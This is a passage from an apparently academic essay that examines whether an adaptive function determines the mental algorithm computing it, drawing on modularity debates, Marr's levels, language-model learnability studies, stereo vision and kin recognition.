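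This is a convincing argument against a mind with no built-in standards. But few learning theorists propose such a mind. Even the behaviourists, who explained nearly everything by reward and punishment, assumed that a hungry rat finds food rewarding before anyone trains it.

### A learner with a few built-in preferences

Suppose instead that a girl is born with two dispositions. She becomes attached to people she grows up with, and she feels a share of the pleasure and distress of anyone she is attached to. If she feels half of her brother's pleasure and distress, she will give up a fruit when she can see that he would enjoy it more than twice as much as she would. This is Hamilton's rule for siblings, with pleasure in place of reproduction, but she never represents the rule or estimates relatedness. She learns by trial and error which acts please her brother, and she could learn to crack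 nuts by the same procedure.

Step 3 doesn't apply to this girl, because she can judge how well she did by her own feelings. This design is hypothetical, and it works only if pleasure correlated well enough with reproduction in ancestral life, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

Cosmides and Tooby anticipated this sort of reply. They consider a person who eats what smells good, and answer that a preference for certain smells is already innate knowledge about a particular domain, so the learner is no longer general-purpose. That is right by their definition, which also makes the girl's attachment to her housemates domain-specific. But the argument then shows only that *something* in the mind must be specific to kin, not that the learning procedure is.

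The 1987 chapter offers two possibilities, that all innate mechanisms are domain-general or that some are specialised. One or two inborn feelings would be enough to make the second true. Elsewhere Tooby and Cosmides describe the mind as a confederation of hundreds or thousands of dedicated computers, but the solvability test does not show that there are anywhere near that many.

Their examples do show limits to what a few preferences can achieve. The attachment that makes the girl generous to her brother will not stop her from having sex with him or giving him an infection. She needs further dispositions to avoid those, and more still as the number of adaptive problems grows. Preferences also help little where the first mistake is fatal. Cosmides and Tooby imagine someone who sees a tiger bounding towards her and has to consider filing her toenails, turning a cartwheel and singing a song.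 Her fear lets her recognise that the situation is bad, but she needs a very short list of responses, such as running, fighting or hiding.

Cosmides and Tooby mention an intermediate case, Garcia and Koelling's 1966 discovery that an animal can learn in a single trial to connect the taste of a food with sickness several hours later. The animal still learns by association, but it has a strong built-in bias about which events belong together. How much selection must add to a general learner therefore depends on the problem, especially on how quickly feedback comes and whether the learner survives its mistakes. Helping a brother, for example, is a daily problem, and people can survive getting it wrong.

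### Special knowledge or special machinery?

Philosophers soon noticed that a task can require something specific without requiring a specialised mechanism. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, considers the claim that the mind consists largely or entirely of innate, special-purpose mechanisms, or modules. He contrasts this with what he calls the Library Model, in which the mind has innate bodies of information about particular subjects, such as language or physical objects, but general-purpose mechanisms do all the reasoning with them. Samuels argues that the solvability argument gives no reason to prefer modules to this model.

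For kin, the library might contain the proposition that one should help a sibling when the benefit is more than twice the cost. The learner then doesn't need to discover the rule, so step 3 doesn't count against the model. But such a proposition is inert, as Samuels says of bodies of knowledge, and affects behaviour only when some mechanism uses it. The Library Model also seems to need something that makes the person care about acting on the proposition, like the girl's feelings above.

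Samuels also distinguishes two things that evolutionary psychologists might mean by a module. It could be a separate piece of hardware, like a pocket calculator, or a specialised program, like the word processor and the Tetris game that run on one ordinary computer. Special hardware implies special programs, but special programs don't require special hardware. Cosmides and Tooby have used both comparisons. They have also said that their mechanisms have specialised procedures, specialised representations, "or both". The "or" weakens their claim and brings it quite close to the Library Model.

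Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, accept more of the evolutionary case. They treat information and mechanism as separate choices, each of which can be general or specific, and agree that a mind with only general information is hopeless. That leaves specific information with either general mechanisms, as in Samuels's library, or specific ones. In their view, under the evolutionary argument a design must be able to solve all the adaptive problems our ancestors faced, and it must have outperformed its competitors. Drawing on artificial intelligence, they think the library design might meet the first requirement but not the second.

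If so, the solvability test doesn't eliminate the general-purpose mechanism, and only the competition in step 6 does. That elimination is much less certain, because it depends on knowing which rival designs actually arose and what resources it took to build and run them, and we can't derive either from Hamilton's rule.

Wheeler and Atkinson also argue that in many evolutionary scenarios there may be no robust distinction between specialised and general mechanisms. They define a domain as an adaptive problem or a set of suitably related ones, but nobody has a good account of which problems are suitably related. If selection favoured solutions to several related problems at the same time, the result might be a single mechanism that serves all of them, which could be called either specialised for the set or general across its members.

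Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who made "module" a standard term in 1983, gave a different argument against the conclusion. He thought that perception and language are modular, chiefly because they can't use most of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. But a system cut off from most of a person's knowledge could not decide what to believe, because anything the person knows may turn out to be relevant. Botany, for instance, could in principle bear on astronomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) finds this argument difficult to resist for modules in Fodor's sense. Defenders of massive modularity, such as Peter Carruthers, avoid it by dropping the requirement that modules be cut off in this way.

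Fodor also asked how a mind made only of specialists could send each problem to the right one. Before the mechanism for social exchange could process a conversation, some other mechanism would have to recognise it as an offer and not a threat, and that mechanism would apparently have to be general. H. Clark Barrett replied that specialists could work like enzymes, which float among many kinds of molecule and act only on those that fit them. Perception could put its results in a common workspace, where each specialist would process whatever matched its template. This answers Fodor's objection in principle by showing that a mind of specialists could work. But it doesn't establish that a mind with a general learner would fail, which the solvability argument was supposed to show.

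### Do the two sides mean the same thing?

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think forty years of argument about modules have settled so little because the two sides are describing the mind at different levels. Fodor worked at what they call the intentional level, where there is a "you" who believes and decides, and his modules are the parts of the mind that this "you" cannot access. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there are only mechanisms with inputs and outputs. No mechanism at that level has access to everything, so it makes no sense to single out some of them as cut off. If "module" just means a mechanism with an evolved function, they add, then massive modularity is "boringly axiomatic".

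Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, answers that many people on both sides mean something more definite. They call a mechanism modular if it is domain-specific, meaning it handles only a narrow range of information. Whether all our mechanisms are domain-specific is an empirical question. Egeland notes that, with a few further assumptions, one can derive Hamilton's rule from the Price equation, a general mathematical description of how selection changes a population, but one can't derive massive modularity in the same way.

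Egeland's example is intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is easier to explain if the tests all draw on some general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that modularity could also explain this pattern if specialised mechanisms have parts in common and people differ in the quality of those parts.

Egeland is right about this, and Marr's levels help to show why. Pietraszewski and Wertz's functional level combines Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. At the computational level, it is nearly a truism that an evolved mind performs many different jobs. Whether it uses a separate procedure for each job is an algorithmic question, which the solvability argument was meant to answer. Combining the two levels makes the claim about separate procedures seem as safe as the claim about many jobs. Clarifying the word "module"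 doesn't resolve the disagreement about whether the procedures are separate.

### The precedent from grammar

Cosmides and Tooby were encouraged by the earlier success of the linguist Noam Chomsky. In the 1950s he asked what a speaker of English must know to produce all the grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones. He then argued that the behaviourists' learning mechanisms could not supply that knowledge.

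The mathematical part of his case concerns finite-state grammars. Such a grammar builds a sentence one word at a time, and the options for the next word depend only on which of a fixed number of states the grammar is in. English allows one construction inside another, as in "if either Ann stays or Ben leaves, then Carl will sing". In such sentences, each "if" must be paired with a "then", and each "either" with an "or".

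Consider a simplified language in which some number of ifs must be followed by the same number of thens. A device with ten states has to distinguish eleven situations if it may have read anything from zero to ten ifs. Two of the situations must therefore put it in the same state. From then on it treats them alike, and it will accept the wrong number of thens in at least one of them. Adding states only moves the problem to a greater depth. (Nobody actually says sentences with eleven nested clauses. The proof is about a rule of grammar that has no stated limit, since any device with a limited memory, including a brain, is strictly speaking finite-state.)

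A learner that can acquire only finite-state grammars therefore can't acquire a grammar with unlimited nesting. The 1987 chapter also reports that Chomsky's work convinced many psychologists that *no* general-purpose mechanism could learn a natural grammar under natural conditions. The proof doesn't support this much larger claim. A finite-state device can handle nesting if one adds a memory in which it stacks up unfinished constructions, and such a memory is as useful for brackets in arithmetic as for clauses in English. The proof shows that a learner of English must be more powerful than a finite-state device, but such a learner need not be specialised for language.

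Chomsky had a separate argument for specialisation, based on how little evidence children get. They hear a limited sample of sentences, mostly without corrections, yet arrive at much the same grammar. This is a proper solvability test, but its result depends on what a general learner can extract from the sample, and in 1987 nobody had a general learner good enough to try.

### What language models have added

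Neural language models have since made the experiment possible. They learn by predicting words in text, and nobody tells them which sentences are ungrammatical, although every wrong prediction provides some feedback. Most use the transformer, a network design that engineers also apply to images and proteins. The transformer has its own inductive bias, but nobody built the rules of grammar into it.

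Commercial models read far more text than any child could hear, so their fluency is little evidence of how children learn. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, removes much of this advantage. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) explains that entrants had to train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly the most that a child hears by the age of 13, or 10 million in a stricter version. The text included speech to children, film subtitles and Wikipedia. One test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "the cats near the door sleep" and "the cats near the door sleeps". The best entries scored around 85% with the larger corpus and around 80% with the smaller one, compared with 50% for guessing.

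These results count heavily against the claim that no general-purpose mechanism could learn grammar from a realistic amount of language, but they don't show that children learn in this way. Children speak in complex sentences long before the age of 13, and they don't learn to do so from Wikipedia articles. The first competition also set no limit on how many times a model could go through its corpus. The organisers introduced a limit of ten passes in 2025.

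The choice of training text can matter too. In *How Poor Is the Stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained networks only on transcripts of speech to children and tested how they formed questions. To turn "the dog that has eaten can run" into "can the dog that has eaten run?", a speaker has to find the main verb phrase and move its auxiliary to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary instead, giving "has the dog that eaten can run?" Children avoid this mistake, but the networks' answers fitted the simpler rule better than the correct one. On this point of grammar, at least, the networks lacked something that children have, either a feature of the learner or experience beyond the transcribed speech.

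Chomsky has objected that language models would learn impossible languages, ones no human could acquire, just as easily as real ones, and so we can't learn anything about human language from them. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the first claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2-type models on altered versions of the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some versions, reversed part of the text in others, and in others put the marker for a verb's ending four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered languages. The difference was large for thorough shuffling and smaller for some of the subtler changes.

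The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the counting experiment lacked the right comparison. Human languages have rules that depend on how words group into phrases, and the interesting question is whether models prefer such rules to counting. But in the control version the marker stood next to the verb, a rule that requires neither phrases nor counting.

Tests on more languages have weakened the original result. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) used 12 languages from four families and found that a small GPT-2 model mostly preferred a real language to its own impossible variants, but did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) also looked beyond English, and reported that in most cases the model learned the real and impossible versions equally easily. The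 disagreement comes partly from which alterations count as impossible, and few of them have been tested on people.

If Ziv and colleagues are right, a general learner may be able to acquire English, but assuming that humans are such learners still doesn't explain why no community speaks English with a counting rule. The explanation would have to come from some further bias of human learners, or from how people use language and pass it on.

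None of this shows that a content-free learner could learn Hamilton's rule, because a woman who helps her cousin never observes the effect on the spread of her genes, whereas a language model in training gets feedback on its prediction after every word. But the history of the grammar argument does show a weakness in using the solvability test to rule out a whole class of learners. In 1987 Cosmides and Tooby supported their conclusion partly by observing that no one had yet specified a general learning mechanism that could solve the array of problems humans face. That observation applies only to the learners available in 1987, whereas a proof that necessary information is missing applies to every learner that lacks it, including those nobody has invented.

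## Why does the adaptive function leave the algorithm open?

Even after a solvability test has eliminated every mechanism that lacks the information it needs, the remaining mechanisms can differ in two ways. They may compute different functions that served our ancestors equally well, or they may compute the same function by different procedures. To infer the algorithm from the adaptive function, we must therefore establish both which of the equally adaptive functions the mind computes and how it computes it.

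Marr's levels make it easy to mistake two gaps for one because, as McClamrock argues, the word "level" conflates a change of grain with a change of contextual function. Going from "it adds" to "it adds column by column" changes the grain, since the second description gives more detail about the same process. "It charges shoppers the right amount" changes the context by describing what the adding achieves in a shop.

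### Different functions, equal success

Selection depends on the effects that behaviour had in past environments. In 1987 Cosmides and Tooby wrote that a trait need only be beneficial on balance, meaning that how often it helps multiplied by how much it helps must exceed how often it harms multiplied by how much it harms. Quite different computed functions can have the same net benefit.

Some birds lay their eggs in the nests of other species, and the foster parents feed a chick that may grow much bigger than they are. Al-Shawaf, in *Levels of Analysis and Explanatory Progress in Psychology*, explains that the parents respond to cues such as how loudly a chick begs and how conspicuously coloured its open mouth is. The parasite chick supplies the same cues. The adaptive function of the parents' feeding system is to feed their own young, but its computed function maps loudness and colour to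 an amount of food. In a place without parasites, a bird that fed loud chicks and a bird that recognised its own chicks would have fed the same chicks. Unless recognition had some disadvantage of its own, selection could not have favoured one over the other.

Two functions can also tie when they lead to different behaviour. In an invented example, one nest in 20 contains a parasite that destroys the host's whole brood of four. A bird that accepts every egg raises 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 chicks on average. A bird that throws out any odd-looking egg always gets rid of the parasite, but it also throws out one of its own eggs in one nest out of five, so it raises an average of 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 chicks. The two birds behave differently in about a quarter of their nests but have equal success. If one nest in ten contained a parasite, the bird that accepts every egg would raise only 3.6 chicks on average, and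 the other would have the advantage. Predicting which function evolved would therefore require knowing how common the parasites were.

*Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* (Nettle and Scott-Phillips, 2023) compares two evolutionary accounts of human obesity. Both start from the problem of getting enough energy in an uncertain world, but they propose different computed functions. In the simpler account, people have an unlimited appetite for sweet and fatty food because such food was scarce in the past. In the other, appetite also depends on how plentiful and predictable food is. Choosing between them took evidence about living people, which favors the second account. Researchers have known for decades about mechanisms that regulate how much sugar people eat, and obesity in the West mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, although the rich can afford whatever food they like.

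Sometimes an adaptive problem requires no computation. Grantham and Nichols pointed out in 1999 that some animals deal with predators through features of their bodies.

### Is Marr's "why" a biological explanation?

One could try to close this gap by defining Marr's computational level as adaptive function. The biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what it is for, how it evolved, how it develops in the individual, and what mechanism produces it. Biologists call answers to the first two "ultimate" explanations and answers to the other two "proximate". Al-Shawaf considers Marr's computational theory "roughly equivalent" to Tinbergen's question about function, and divides Tinbergen's mechanism into Marr's algorithm and hardware levels.

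Marr and Tinbergen both wanted to know what problem a system solves, but answering Marr's "why" doesn't require knowing the system's history. The eye-movement circuit that Bechtel and Shagrir discuss has to integrate velocity to get position, and so would the circuit in a newly built robot eye. An ultimate explanation has to add that animals with such circuits left more offspring than those without them.

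Marr's computational level also includes the "what", the function that a system computes. This is a fact about how the animal works now, and Tinbergen would have counted it as part of the mechanism. Classifying the whole computational level as "function" makes it easy to confuse the mapping from begging calls to food with the adaptive function of feeding one's young. Al-Shawaf's explanation of the foster parents depends on distinguishing the two. I think most biologists would agree that Nettle and Scott-Phillips describe the relation better when they write that evolutionary psychology of Cosmides and Tooby's kind uses adaptive function as a guide in trying to answer Tinbergen's question about mechanism.

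Researchers can still learn a good deal about the computed function from a hypothesis about adaptive function. For example, Al-Shawaf discusses the hypothesis that disgust evolved to reduce infection, which predicts that people will be more easily disgusted when they are ill, less disgusted by their relatives, and inclined to err on the side of caution. He cites studies that support each prediction. All three predictions concern what triggers disgust and how strongly, not the procedure by which the brain gets from the trigger to the feeling.

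Al-Shawaf accepts that several possible mechanisms could serve the same function. He thinks this makes psychologists too cautious, if anything, because they may guess the wrong mechanism and then reject a correct hypothesis about function. That is a fair point about function, but the danger with hypotheses about mechanism is accepting them too easily. If three different mechanisms would all make sick people more easily disgusted, finding that sick people are more easily disgusted doesn't favor any one of the three.

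### Does the analysis ever get past behaviour?

In *What can evolutionary psychology tell us about cognitive architecture?*, Dickins (2003) argues that an analysis of adaptation always stays at the level of behaviour. It describes what an animal had to do in which circumstances. Philosophers call such a description extensional, because it only pairs inputs with outputs, as a printed multiplication table does. A claim about the mind's architecture is partly intensional, because it concerns how the mind produces those pairs. Any computable function has infinitely many algorithms, so we can't tell from the pairs which algorithm produced them.

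Dickins applies this to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying one's partner. In game theory a "strategy" is only a pattern of behaviour, so an animal could follow it using a specialised program for social exchange or, he suggests, by registering reward and punishment and learning which circumstances go with each. He thinks we might prefer to explain food sharing among vampire bats in the second way. The game theory that Cosmides and Tooby used can't rule out such a learner, though it would take a simulation to show that one really arrives at tit for tat.

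Dickins also discusses a stronger claim by Kennair. Kennair argued in 2002 that a suitable evolutionary analysis leaves a set of algorithms small enough to test, because natural selection posed only a finite number of adaptive problems. But a finite number of problems doesn't imply a small number of algorithms, since even a single problem, such as sorting a pack of cards, can be solved by any number of algorithms.

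Dickins's argument takes too narrow a view of behavioural data. Besides final answers, psychologists record response times and errors, and two algorithms with the same answers may differ in both. Selection can also favour one algorithm over another with the same outputs, for example if the slower one makes an animal more likely to be caught by a predator. Behaviour and selection therefore both provide some evidence about algorithms, but one can use it only by knowing how fast each algorithm would run in a brain.

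### Fitting a task

Even if a function has many possible mechanisms, that doesn't explain what makes any one of them suitable. In *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, Rumana rejects the view, found in some of Shagrir and Bechtel's work, that a mechanism suits its task because the same mathematical description applies to both.

Rumana objects that a task is different from its solution. Marr studied how the eye could find the edges of objects in an image. He proposed that it blurs the image slightly to remove noise and then marks the places where brightness changes most steeply. This works fairly well, but it misses rounded edges, where brightness changes gradually, and it marks patches of glare that aren't edges. Machine vision now tends to use other methods, such as one that John Canny published in 1986. If the task were to compute Marr's formula, Canny's method would not count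 as a way of finding edges.

On Rumana's own account, a mechanism fits a task by satisfying the constraints on doing it better than chance. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. One can find the ball's price, five cents, by substitution, by elimination or by drawing a graph. All three methods respect the same rules of algebra, as any reliable method must. A task analysis lists such shared requirements, so it can't be used to choose between the methods that meet them.

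The barn owl shows how much a task analysis can leave out. In complete darkness, an owl can turn its head to within a degree or two of a sound. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left, and the owl's direction of gaze has to depend on this delay. For sounds in front of the bird, researchers have found a simple formula:

direction in degrees = 0.38 × delay in microseconds − 0.54

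A delay of 100 microseconds means the sound is about 37 degrees to one side. Rumana sketches a machine that could do this task with two working parts, and counts ten in the owl's mechanism.

Rumana's explanation for the difference, which is partly speculative, is that the owl has to do more than locate sounds. Information about the sound has to pass through a brain region that weighs many demands on the owl's movements, and to avoid interference it must arrive as activity in a small cluster of neurons. The owl needs six parts to concentrate the information this way, and four more to spread it out again into a movement of the whole head. If this is right, someone who worked out the owl's mechanism from the problem of locating sounds alone would have missed most of it.

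### One function, several algorithms

The difference between a function and an algorithm that computes it is easiest to see where people have written the algorithms themselves. For example, the function might be to put 1,000 cards with different numbers on them in ascending order, whatever order they start in.

Many people sort a hand of playing cards by what programmers call insertion sort. They take up each new card and compare it with the cards already in order until they find its place. In the worst case, they have to compare it with all of those cards. The total is then

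0 + 1 + 2 + … + 999 = (1,000 × 999) / 2 = 499,500 comparisons.

Merge sort divides the cards into two halves, sorts each half by the same method, and then combines the halves by repeatedly comparing their lowest remaining cards and taking the lower one. Combining two piles takes fewer comparisons than there are cards in them. Ten rounds of halving are enough to reduce 1,000 cards to single cards, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the whole sort takes fewer than 10 × 1,000 comparisons. The exact worst case is 8,977.

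Insertion sort and merge sort leave the cards in the same order. Timing them would help to tell them apart, because doubling the number of cards roughly quadruples the worst-case time for insertion sort but only a little more than doubles it for merge sort. We also can't assume that an efficient designer would choose merge sort. If 1,000 cards arrive already in order, insertion sort can finish after 999 comparisons, while an ordinary merge sort still makes about 5,000. The better method depends on the order in which cards usually arrive, which the function doesn't specify.

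### Two theories of depth vision

In Marr's own research, for example, he and Poggio proposed two algorithms for matching the two eyes' images. If each eye sees four identical dots, there are 16 possible matches, and only four of them are correct. The psychologist Béla Julesz had shown that people can still find the right matches in pairs of images that each look like random dots, where the matches are the only clue to depth. When people view the two images together, they see shapes at different depths.

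Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, derived two rules from facts about the physical world. The first is that each item in one image should have at most one match in the other, because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time. The second is the smoothness assumption applied to disparity, the difference between an item's positions in the two images.

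Their first algorithm is a network with one cell for every possible match. Cells that stand for neighbouring points at the same disparity support one another. Cells that stand for rival matches along the same line of sight inhibit one another. At each step, every cell updates its state:

new state = σ(support − ε × rivals + initial state)

Here "support" and "rivals" are the numbers of active cells of each kind, ε sets the strength of the inhibition, and σ turns the cell on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose ε is 2, the threshold is 3, and every possible match starts at 1. A correct match with eight active supporters and two active rivals gets 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 and stays on. A false match with two active supporters and four active rivals gets 2 − 8 + 1 = −5 and goes off. The network settles after a number of such steps. It solved Julesz's random-dot images this way.

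Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, kept the same two rules but proposed a very different algorithm. It filters each image at several degrees of coarseness. The coarsest version has few details to confuse, so they are easy to match but give only a rough depth. This rough depth then guides the eyes inwards or outwards until the finer details nearly line up and become easy to match too. A memory stores the depth of each part of the scene as the eyes move over it.

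Both algorithms came from the same task analysis, so Marr and Poggio had to rely on evidence about people to choose between them. Eye movements seem to matter for human depth vision, but the network doesn't need them. Some people still see depth when one image is 15% larger than the other, and people can tolerate severe blurring of one image, which suggests that the brain matches coarse and fine detail separately. There was also evidence that the brain sorts disparities into a few broad pools, while the network requires many finely tuned detectors. The eyes can fuse two images only over a range of about 0.1 to 0.3 degrees. Such a small range contains few false matches, so an elaborate process for removing them seems unnecessary.

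Once people have fused two images, they can go on seeing depth while an experimenter moves the images to a separation at which they could not have fused them initially. This seemed to favour the network, because cells that support one another would resist change, but Marr and Poggio pointed out that a memory of the scene's depth could have the same effect. They allowed that the matching might still be cooperative, and proposed further experiments to find out.

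Grimson (1984), in *Computational Experiments with a Feature Based Stereo Algorithm*, reports several changes to the second algorithm after trials on natural images, especially aerial photographs. Researchers have also proposed other rules for matching. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* suggests that the best balance between a rule's effectiveness and its flexibility may vary between species.

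### Can behaviour identify a representation?

In 1978 the psychologist John R. Anderson argued that behavioural evidence cannot settle some disputes about the mind. At the time, some psychologists thought that people imagine an object turning by turning something like a picture, while others thought that they revise something like a written description.

Anderson pointed out that a representation predicts nothing until one adds a process that uses it, and that a suitable process can make up for a change of representation. Let P be a mental picture and T the process that turns it. Let f be a translation from pictures into descriptions that preserves every distinction between them. A theorist who prefers descriptions can then propose the process

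T′ = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

which means translating the description back into a picture, turning the picture, and translating the result into a description again. Applied to the description f(P), this gives f(T(P)), the description of the turned picture. The two theories therefore predict the same answers to every question about the object.

The second process need not involve a picture. If the description is a list of coordinates, a quarter turn to the left changes every (x, y) into (−y, x). For example, a corner at (3, 1) moves to (−1, 3), which is where turning a drawing would put it.

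Reaction times do not show whether people represent an object as a picture or as a description. People take longer to compare two objects when one is turned further from the other, as one would expect if they gradually turn a mental picture. But the description theory predicts the same delays if the description's coordinates change by one degree at a time. Anderson concluded that psychologists could not establish which kind of representation people use without decisive physiological evidence.

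His argument is sound but does less damage than it may seem to. It shows that behaviour can't identify a representation on its own, though behaviour can still exclude many *combinations* of representation and process. And the two theories aren't equally good explanations of the delays. Nothing about a list of coordinates requires it to change one degree at a time, so the description theory has to assume this in order to fit the data. That is a reason to prefer the picture theory, though it isn't proof. (Anderson himself later turned to rational analysis, which predicts behaviour from the task and the environment.)

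### Two ways to recognise a sibling

The same difficulties arise for kin recognition, as Cosmides and Tooby explained in 1987. Members of one species might recognise relatives by their resemblance to themselves or their family, and members of another by early imprinting on whoever is nearby. Both programs perform the same adaptive function, but they use different information and process it differently.

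In an ordinary family, a rule based on a shared childhood and a rule based on resemblance pick out the same people. They disagree only when something unusual separates the two cues:

| Person | Shared-childhood rule | Resemblance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling who grew up in the same home | Sibling | Sibling |
| Sibling who grew up elsewhere | Not a sibling | Sibling |
| Unrelated child who grew up in the same home | Sibling | Not a sibling |
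| Unrelated child who grew up elsewhere | Not a sibling | Not a sibling |

If nearly all our ancestors' siblings grew up with them and nearly all other children grew up elsewhere, selection had little opportunity to favour one rule over the other. To find out which rule people use, a researcher has to look for unusual cases, such as siblings raised apart or unrelated children raised together.

Al-Shawaf describes two of them. In Taiwanese "minor marriages", families betrothed a young boy and girl and brought them up together in the boy's home. As adults, these couples often felt little attraction to each other and had many affairs and divorces. In the opposite case, brothers and sisters who grew up apart have sometimes become attracted to each other as adults. Both findings favour the shared-childhood rule. The minor marriages are the better evidence. Attraction between siblings is rare and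 people have strong reasons to hide it, so the known cases may not be typical.

Task analysis has also led to a more detailed prediction about how people recognize siblings. An older child can see its mother nursing a new baby, which is very good evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child can't have seen its older siblings as newborns, so it has to rely on having grown up with them. Lieberman and colleagues therefore predicted in 2007 that people who saw their mother nursing a sibling will ignore how long they lived with that sibling, while people who didn't will rely on it. Al-Shawaf rightly treats this as a precise prediction about mechanism.

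Even so, this prediction is about which function is computed, and several procedures could compute the same function. Suppose the strength of the feeling that someone is a sibling runs from 0 to 10. One procedure first checks whether the person saw the nursing. If so, the answer is 10, and if not, it is the number of years the two lived together, up to 10. Another procedure always uses both cues. It starts with the number of years, adds 10 if the person saw the nursing, and reduces any total above 10 to 10. After nursing and six years together, it gets 16 and reduces this to 10. The two procedures give the same answer for every family, however unusual, so only something like timing or a recording from the brain could distinguish them.

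### The critics' case

Several critics think evolutionary psychologists rarely establish even the adaptive function securely. Elisabeth Lloyd argued in 1999 that Cosmides and Tooby's account of social exchange did not meet evolutionary biologists' standards of proof. In *Adapting Minds* (2005), David Buller argued that we can't describe our ancestors' adaptive problems in enough detail, partly because those problems depended on the psychology our ancestors already had. Robert Richardson argued in a 2007 book that we lack the historical evidence about variation and selection needed to explain a trait as an adaptation.

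Barrett, Pollet and Stulp (2014), in *From computers to cultivation*, focus on the step from function to mechanism. They respond to the evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban. Biologists had found tiny interlocking gears in a jumping insect and inferred from the gears' form alone that they synchronise its legs, and Kurzban asked why evolutionary psychologists may not reason the same way. Barrett and colleagues reply that biologists can see the gears, whereas psychologists infer a mental mechanism from reliable behaviour and then have only that behaviour as evidence of the mechanism's form.

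Barrett and colleagues add that reliable behaviour need not come from a stable mechanism. When Prinz and colleagues simulated a small circuit that controls a rhythm in the lobster, they found more than 400,000 versions of the circuit with virtually the same output. This variation is at Marr's implementation level. The circuits might all carry out one algorithm, just as mechanical and electronic cash registers can both add in columns. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether algorithms vary as much as circuits do, which is the question Barrett and colleagues raise.

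Their other example is a rival explanation of incest avoidance. Among the Nuer, a cattle-herding people of Sudan, some couples defy the rules against incest and run away together. If their children thrive, the neighbours regard the union as blessed. People can therefore learn about the effects of inbreeding from their community, without observing them over a lifetime. Barrett and colleagues are right that Cosmides and Tooby neglected this possibility. But learning from the community doesn't explain the minor marriages, where the community told the couple to sleep together and they were reluctant. Barrett and colleagues accept that growing up together reduces sexual interest, so on their view people may have both kinds of mechanism.

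### What does narrowing require?

Cosmides and Tooby answer much of this criticism well by arguing that a task analysis can help researchers discover a mechanism without identifying it uniquely. They compare the researcher to a programmer trying to understand an unknown program in machine code. If she knows it is a text editor, she can look for the part that deletes a word. By contrast, a researcher who never thinks about function will not look for a program that recognises kin.

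Nettle and Scott-Phillips defend the approach similarly. Cosmides and Tooby assumed that there is roughly one psychological mechanism for each problem that evolutionary biologists have theories about, such as choosing a mate or exchanging favours. Natural selection need not have divided up the mind the way biologists divided up their subject, but the assumption gave researchers a starting point, and they can revise it if it leads to no new findings. Nettle and Scott-Phillips also say that the approach is compatible with many hypotheses about any one mechanism. For example, Cosmides and her rival Dan Sperber accept the same evolutionary principles but disagree about why people do better on some versions of the card-choosing task than on others.

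For discovery, then, a researcher needs only a few candidates that predict different results. It doesn't matter much if the list is incomplete, because if an experiment refutes every candidate, the researcher can look for more. To conclude that the surviving candidate is the actual mechanism, the researcher must also say which candidates were on the list and have some reason to think that nothing important was missing. Cosmides and Tooby's later claim that very few programs could solve an adaptive problem would provide such a reason, but they did not list the programs.

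Computer scientists can sometimes meet both requirements. Suppose a machine sorts 1,000 cards by comparing two at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ arrangements. The cards can arrive in 1,000! arrangements (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), and the machine has to distinguish them all. So 2ᵏ ≥ 1,000!, and k must be at least 8,530 in the worst case. This minimum holds for every sorting method based on comparisons, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

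But one can also sort cards without comparing them. If they are numbered 000 to 999, one can deal them into ten piles by their last digit, stack the piles in order, and repeat with the middle digit and then the first. After the third round, the cards are in order. The proof about comparisons is correct, but one can use it to work out how an unfamiliar machine sorts only if one already knows that the machine works by comparing.

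Researchers may be able to list nearly all the cues used in kin recognition, but listing all the ways a brain could combine them is much harder. Dickins recommends simulating agents with as little built-in structure as possible and adding more only when they fail at the task. This at least produces definite candidates, in order of simplicity, although Dickins acknowledges that evolution need not have arrived at the simplest one. Narrowing the list further requires knowing which operations a brain can perform and the resources each one requires.

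## What must be added to the function to predict the algorithm?

If a function doesn't determine which algorithm computes it, a psychologist needs further assumptions to predict the algorithm. Over the past few decades, researchers have tried assuming that the mind works as well as possible, that it balances performance against mental effort, and that it doesn't carry out computations that would take too long.

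### Rational analysis

John R. Anderson, who had argued in 1978 that behaviour can't identify a representation on its own, proposed in 1990 that psychologists start from the task and the environment. He assumed that the mind adapts behaviour to its circumstances in the best possible way. According to van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, this was meant to reduce underdetermination. Any limited set of observations fits many functions, but few of those functions would serve the organism equally well. Anderson's method, rational analysis, has six steps:

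1. Specify the goals of the system precisely.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Make minimal assumptions about its computational limits.
4. Derive the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare this prediction with the evidence.
6. If the prediction is wrong, revise the assumptions and repeat.

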